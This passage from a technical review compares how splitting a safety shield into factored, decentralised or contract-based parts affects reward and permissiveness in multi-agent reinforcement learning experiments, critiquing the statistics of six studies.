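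Delays at the borders between regions account for less than 2 of the 36 points lost on MIT, since the agents needed only 1.6 more steps. Wall collisions could explain the rest. Agents under the factored shield took 12 steps more than the shortest route. If about four of those steps hit a wall, each losing 10 points instead of 1, the reward would fall by about 33. The total may also include penalties for blocked actions.

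CQ-learning was also unreliable on the MIT map. Without a shield, it earned a reward of only 30.38, less than under the factored shield. Independent Q-learning, a simpler method in which each agent always ignores the other, earned 77.33 without a shield, more than CQ-learning earned under either shield, and had no collisions in the test episodes. Because rewards vary this much between learners and are reported without error ranges, the MIT result is weak evidence that splitting the shield halves the reward.

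The loss in steps is clearest on SUNY, where agents under the monolithic shield took about 2 steps more than the shortest route and agents under the factored shield took about 4 more. On ISR, the factored shield added only 0.3 steps.

### The same maps with a decentralised shield

Melcer and colleagues adapted these four maps to test their decentralised shields. Two agents had to swap places, and each received a reward of 100 when both had arrived. They started at either fixed or random positions. Each agent trained for 2.5 million steps using ordinary tabular Q-learning.

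The researchers also built a task in which two particles move on a grid with momentum. One particle starts to the upper left of the other and must reach its lower right without colliding with it or moving more than 10 units away in either direction. Both agents receive a reward of 100 when it succeeds. The agents observe relative positions and velocities in the full version of the task, and only positions in the partial version. They used Deep Q-Networks, which replace the table with a neural network.

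The table gives average returns with standard errors, which indicate how far an average might be off by chance. The last column is calculated from the others, on the assumption that all runs are independent:

| Task | Start | Monolithic | Decentralised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | fixed | 90.4 ± 0.6 | 89.9 ± 0.5 | −0.5 ± 0.8 |
| MIT | fixed | 72.0 ± 0.8 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | −0.4 ± 0.9 |
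| Pentagon | fixed | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 82.0 ± 5.8 | −7.0 ± 5.8 |
| SUNY | fixed | 83.3 ± 1.4 | 86.6 ± 0.6 | +3.3 ± 1.5 |
| ISR | random | 78.6 ± 2.2 | 76.1 ± 2.0 | −2.5 ± 3.0 |
| MIT | random | 82.6 ± 0.2 | 83.2 ± 0.2 | +0.6 ± 0.3 |
| Pentagon | random | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 80.3 ± 3.5 | −8.1 ± 3.5 |
| SUNY | random | 78.1 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 1.7 | −5.0 ± 1.7 |
| Particles, partial view | fixed | 70.9 ± 5.8 | 82.8 ± 2.3 | +11.9 ± 6.2 |
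| Particles, partial view | random | 70.8 ± 1.7 | 80.5 ± 1.4 | +9.7 ± 2.2 |
| Particles, full view | fixed | 91.6 ± 0.0 | 91.6 ± 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Particles, full view | random | 94.6 ± 0.1 | 94.6 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |

The partial-view results come from 50 random seeds and all the others from 10. As expected, no shielded agent violated safety.

The large loss on the MIT map did not recur, so the map alone does not force a composed shield to lose half the reward. The two studies differ in their tasks, learners, training lengths and types of composed shield, and it is unclear which difference matters.

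Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither shield is consistently better on the grid maps, and this is right, since the decentralised shield had the higher return in two of the eight cases. They also conclude that the differences are generally within the margin of error. This understates the differences, because four of the eight are more than two standard errors from zero, and chance alone would usually produce one at most. Two of these favour the monolithic shield, by 8.1 and 5.0 points, and two favour the decentralised one, by 3.3 and 0.6. Over all eight cases, the decentralised shield earned about 2.5 points less on average, with a standard error of about 1.

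In the Pentagon results, the spread matters as well as the average, because one run in ten that does much worse than the rest lowers the average by about one standard error. With fixed starts, the average fell by 7.0 and the standard error is 5.8, so a single run with a return near 30 could account for most of the loss. With random starts, the average fell by more than two standard errors, so several runs must have done worse.

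That pattern could arise if agents sometimes fail to learn how to pass each other, but it could also have other causes. The training curves show no clear difference in learning speed between the shields.

### Fewer joint actions but a higher return

Among the six studies, only these experiments report both permissiveness and return. Decentralisation reduced the mean number of allowed joint actions by 5 percent on the grid maps and by 4 percent in the particle task (from 21.67 to 20.81). Despite these similar losses, the change in return ranged from −8.1 to +11.9 points.

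Melcer and colleagues built the shield from the agents' relative positions, without any information about walls, so all four maps share the same monolithic shield and the same decentralised one. The count, averaged over shield states, is therefore the same for every map and could not have been used to predict the differences between them. An agent that loses one of its five moves in an open area can usually go around, but in a corridor the lost move may be the only useful one.

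The particle results are stranger because agents with a partial view did about 10 points better under the decentralised shield, even though it allows no joint action that the monolithic one blocks. With a full view, both shields led to equal returns, so the actions lost in decentralisation were not needed for a good policy. One possible reason for the partial-view result is that the shield can infer the particles' velocities from their successive positions, whereas these agents act only on what they see at the moment. Each time the shield replaces an action, it uses information that the agents lack, and a stricter shield replaces actions more often.

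Another possible reason is that the decentralised shield is more predictable for each agent. Whether an agent's proposal gets through depends only on that agent's own mask, whereas under a monolithic shield it may depend on what the other agent proposes at the same moment. Melcer and colleagues do not test either explanation. In a 2024 follow-up on agents with different observations, they report that decentralised shields did not reduce task performance in many of their test domains.

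### One agent with limited sight

In the experiments of Carr and colleagues, a single agent makes all the choices, so no permissiveness is lost to independent masks. The difficulty is that the agent does not know exactly where it is. They used four tasks:

- **Obstacle:** leave a maze with traps, starting from an uncertain position and moving an uncertain distance at each step.
- **Refuel:** drive a rover across a grid with noisy sensors and without running out of energy.
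- **Evade:** reach a door before a faster robot catches the agent.
- **Intercept:** catch a robot before it leaves the grid.

They divided the first two tasks into quadrants and the other two into 16 combinations of the agent's and the robot's regions. They trained agents with five deep learning methods and limited each episode to 100 steps:

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations afterwards | Successful runs during learning | Successful runs afterwards |
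|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 | 25% | 40% |
| Monolithic | 0 | 0 | 90% | 95% |
| Composed | 0 | 0 | 75% | 95% |

Here the loss from splitting the shield appears during learning and disappears by the end. The learning curves for small versions of the tasks show that agents under the composed shield needed slightly more data to reach a similar reward. Carr and colleagues explain that, during learning, the composed shield is less effective at ensuring that the agent reaches its goal. Each part guides the agent only as far as the next region and has to allow for every position from which the agent might enter.

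The final success rate of 95 percent does not prove that the factored shield still allows the best policy, because a run counts as successful however long it takes. A shield that forces a detour could have the same success rate as one that does not. The percentages also have no error ranges. In their introduction, Carr and colleagues write that their method outperforms centralised shielding. Their results support this for the size of problem the method can handle, but not for learning in small tasks, where the monolithic shield did slightly better.

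The composed shield scales better to large mazes. For a 16-by-16 maze with 257 states, the monolithic shield took 6,314 seconds to compute and the composed one took 1,504. For a 20-by-20 maze with 401 states, the monolithic computation exceeded the limit of 100,000 seconds, while the composed one took 1,605. On the smallest maze, with 37 states, the composed shield took longer, at 2 seconds instead of 1.

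In the larger tasks, agents under the composed shield did much better than unshielded agents, but there were no agents under a monolithic shield to compare them with. Splitting the problem also allowed faster training, a benefit unrelated to permissiveness. Agents converged after about 2,000 episodes instead of 3,500 when the researchers let training episodes begin inside any region rather than only at the usual starting positions.

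### Larger teams without a monolithic baseline

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a monolithic shield for more than two agents, so with four agents they tested only a factored shield. The agents had to reach targets across an open space, either along crossing paths or from opposite sides. They used MADDPG, a deep learning method in which each agent models the others' policies. Over 20,000 training episodes, shielded agents never collided, while unshielded agents collided about 207 times on crossing paths and 14,419 times when they started on opposite sides.

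Rewards on the crossing paths were similar with and without the shield. When the agents started on opposite sides, unshielded agents earned higher rewards. Some of that difference may come from avoiding collisions, which would also lower rewards under a monolithic shield, and some may come from splitting the shield into parts, but the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

Comparing two composed shields can at least isolate one source of loss. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding*, by Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, describes a test on four grid maps with four agents each. Agents whose shields could merge when they came close earned higher rewards and needed fewer steps than agents under a factored shield with fixed borders. Neither group collided during training. The results support the view that agents lose time at borders between regions,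 although the paper gives the differences only in charts.

Xiao and colleagues use the step count of unshielded agents as the "ground truth" for how quickly the agents can reach their targets. This is a sensible substitute for a missing monolithic baseline, because no shield can shorten the shortest possible route. Agents with merging shields eventually came close to this step count, so by this measure a monolithic shield could have saved them few further steps.

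The comparison has two weaknesses. In its full account of these experiments, *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares the highest reward and the lowest step count reached during learning, averaged over five runs. These best results show what an agent achieved at least once, not how well it usually did. The merging shields also look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they may allow some actions that a shield with a permanent guarantee would have to block.

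The same paper reports numbers for larger teams in open space, but it compares merging shields with other safety methods instead of other shields. One of these was a control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast agents may approach danger. In a task where agents spread out to reach their targets, the average rewards over 10 test runs were as follows, with higher (less negative) numbers being better:

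| Agents | Merging shields | Control barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −77 | −75 |
| 8 | −112 | −118 |
| 12 | −129 | −138 |

Neither method allowed any collisions. The growing difference suggests the merging shields become less restrictive than the barrier function as the team grows. However, the reported spread is around 10 points in most cases, which is as large as the differences.

### One shield with several learners

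The car platoon and chemical plant of Brorholt and colleagues are the largest systems in these studies for which shields guarantee safety permanently, but their experiments do not measure the permissiveness lost by splitting a shield. Their "centralised" result is for a centralised learner, not a monolithic shield. A single policy picks the joint action for all the cars, and it runs under the same composed shield as the policies it is compared with.

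They compared it with cascading learning, which trains one agent at a time in an order where no agent depends on those trained later. They also trained unshielded agents with MAPPO, a standard method for teams, and penalised unsafe states. In the platoon, the cost is the sum of all the gaps between cars over 100 seconds, so dividing it by 100 seconds and nine gaps gives an average gap:

| Platoon policy | Shield | Cost | Average gap |
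|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | composed | 71,871 | about 80 m |
| Cascading learning, best result | composed | 26,435 | about 29 m |
| MAPPO, best result | none | 16,854 | about 19 m |

The centralised policy did only slightly better than random actions and did not improve with more training. In the chemical plant, where the cost comes from buying material, the lowest costs were 172 for cascading learning, 292 for the centralised policy and 291 for MAPPO. Each experiment was repeated 10 times.

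These results show that the choice of learner matters a great deal under a fixed composed shield, and that a composed shield can leave enough freedom for a useful policy. They do not show how much better the same learner would have done under M, because Brorholt and colleagues could not compute M for either system.

The best MAPPO policy kept the cars about 10 metres closer together than cascading learning did, but Brorholt and colleagues found that it did so by risking a crash. Some of the difference therefore comes from the safety requirement, and some may come from splitting the shield or from the learners. The result doesn't isolate how much permissiveness is lost by splitting the shield.

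The paper includes both a factored and a monolithic shield for the smaller platoon of three cars, so a direct comparison was possible, but it does not report how well agents learned under each.

### Rules that need cooperation

Adalat and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary independent masks with their contracts. They ran every method three times on each of six tasks, for a million steps per run. Their independent learners used either Proximal Policy Optimization or Q-learning. They also trained a single shielded controller that chooses every agent's action, as an upper reference for the reward.

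The table shows the size of each task and the results of the search for contracts. The last column counts the certified contracts that require more than the safety rule.

| Task | Size | Ordinary masks | Candidates | Certified | Stricter than the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | 3 cars, speeds from 0 to 2 | possible | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
| Flatland (trains) | 2 trains, 7 × 3 grid | possible | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
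| Level-Based Foraging | 2 agents, 5 × 5 grid | possible | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
| Connector | 2 agents, 5 × 5 grid | impossible | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
| Warehouse (RWARE) | 2 robots | impossible | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |
| Pressure Plate | 3 agents, 7 × 4 grid | only with a stricter rule | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Adalat and colleagues left out the ordinary masks in Connector and Warehouse, where those masks lose all permissiveness and returns can't measure the loss. In Pressure Plate, the ordinary masks keep the runner away from a goal worth 10 points, so contracts were bound to do better whichever learner the agents used.

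On the other three tasks, which allow a more conventional comparison, Adalat and colleagues report that contracts raised the reward above that of ordinary shields and close to that of the single controller. They plot the returns as learning curves instead of tabulating final values, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with the earlier studies.

In Level-Based Foraging, a stricter contract can increase the reward. Two agents, each too weak to lift the food alone, must choose "load" at the same time. A failed attempt counts as unsafe. Suppose both agents stand next to the food and each has five other actions, all harmless. M then allows 26 joint actions, namely the 25 in which neither agent loads and the one in which both do.

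Independent masks cannot express this set. If either mask contains both "load" and another action, one agent may try to load alone. The designer has two choices:

| Masks | Joint actions allowed | Can the agents collect the food? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent may load | 25 of 26 | no |
| Both agents must load | 1 of 26 | yes |

An ordinary mask must be safe whatever the other agent does, so it always excludes "load", and the agents can never earn the only reward in the task. A contract can require both agents to load together, which secures the reward but removes nearly all their freedom at that moment. The ordinary mask keeps 96 percent of the joint actions that M allows, and the contract keeps 4 percent.

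Adalat and colleagues claim more broadly that agents can learn more easily under a stricter contract, because it solves part of their coordination problem. The foraging example makes this plausible, but the contract there also allows an action that ordinary masks exclude. A test of ease of learning alone would have to compare two contracts that both allow the best policy. In Warehouse, none of the certified contracts is stricter than the safety rule, so added strictness cannot explain the agents' results there.

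The reference controller also complicates the comparison because it has a different shield from the contract agents and makes all the choices itself. If the contract agents earn less, they may have lost safe actions or they may find it harder to learn independently. In Pressure Plate, the search certified only one contract, so the algorithm for choosing among contracts had only one option. In Level-Based Foraging, the researchers switched off the algorithm's exploration bonus because many of the safe contracts led to low rewards, which is a form of tuning that the ordinary shields did not receive.

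### The results side by side

| Study | Tasks | Runs | Monolithic baseline | Measured permissiveness | Measured effect of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, 2021 (earlier work) | 4 grid maps with 2 agents | 10 | yes | no | Reward 0.1 to 5% lower on three maps, 49% lower on one |
| Melcer and colleagues, 2022 (earlier work) | 4 grid maps and a particle task with 2 agents | 10 or 50 | yes | 5% and 4% fewer joint actions | Return from 8.1 points lower to 11.9 points higher |
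| Xiao and colleagues, 2023 (earlier work) | 4 grid maps with 4 agents | 5 | no | no | Fixed borders worse than merging shields |
| Brorholt and colleagues, 2024 (earlier work) | 10-car platoon, plant with 10 units | 10 | no | no | None |
| Carr and colleagues, 2025 | 4 tasks with 1 agent | 10 test episodes per average | small versions only | no | 75% instead of 90% success during learning, 95% for both afterwards |
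| Adalat and colleagues, 2026 | 6 tasks with 2 or 3 agents | 3 | single controller | no | Ordinary masks impossible for two rules, lower reward than contracts elsewhere |

The most serious limit is the small number of agents. Both studies that report team returns under the two kinds of shield used two agents. In the room example, a priority shield keeps two of the three safe joint actions with two agents, but only 2 of 11 with ten. If real tasks behave similarly, experiments with two agents measure the loss where it is smallest. The larger teams that need composed shields have no monolithic shield for comparison.

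The tasks are also small in other ways. For example, the platoon model used by Adalat and colleagues has gaps below 20 and speeds between 0 and 2, much narrower ranges than in the original model by Brorholt and colleagues. Several tasks use a single fixed layout, so a favourable or unfavourable corridor can determine the result.

Moderate losses are hard to detect with only a few runs. With three runs, a standard 95 percent confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations to either side of the average, compared with 0.7 for ten runs. On ISR with random starts, Melcer and colleagues found a difference of 2.5 points with a standard error of 3.0. With that much variation, an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 2.5 points would require roughly 110 runs per shield. Each of their grid runs took about five minutes on one processor core, so the 220 runs for both shields would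 take less than a day on one core.

In all six studies, the researchers had developed one of the composed shields they compared. They also chose the maps, borders and training settings, and a different team might have chosen less favourable ones. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues drew their region borders by hand, as did Carr and colleagues, so their results apply to those particular divisions.

No study varied permissiveness while keeping everything else the same. Melcer and colleagues come closest, but they tested only one decentralised shield for each kind of task. Their algorithm splits the grid shield in less than 30 seconds and can produce different masks when it considers the agents in a different order. Training agents under many shields derived this way from the same monolithic one would show how closely the return follows the share of joint actions that a shield keeps.
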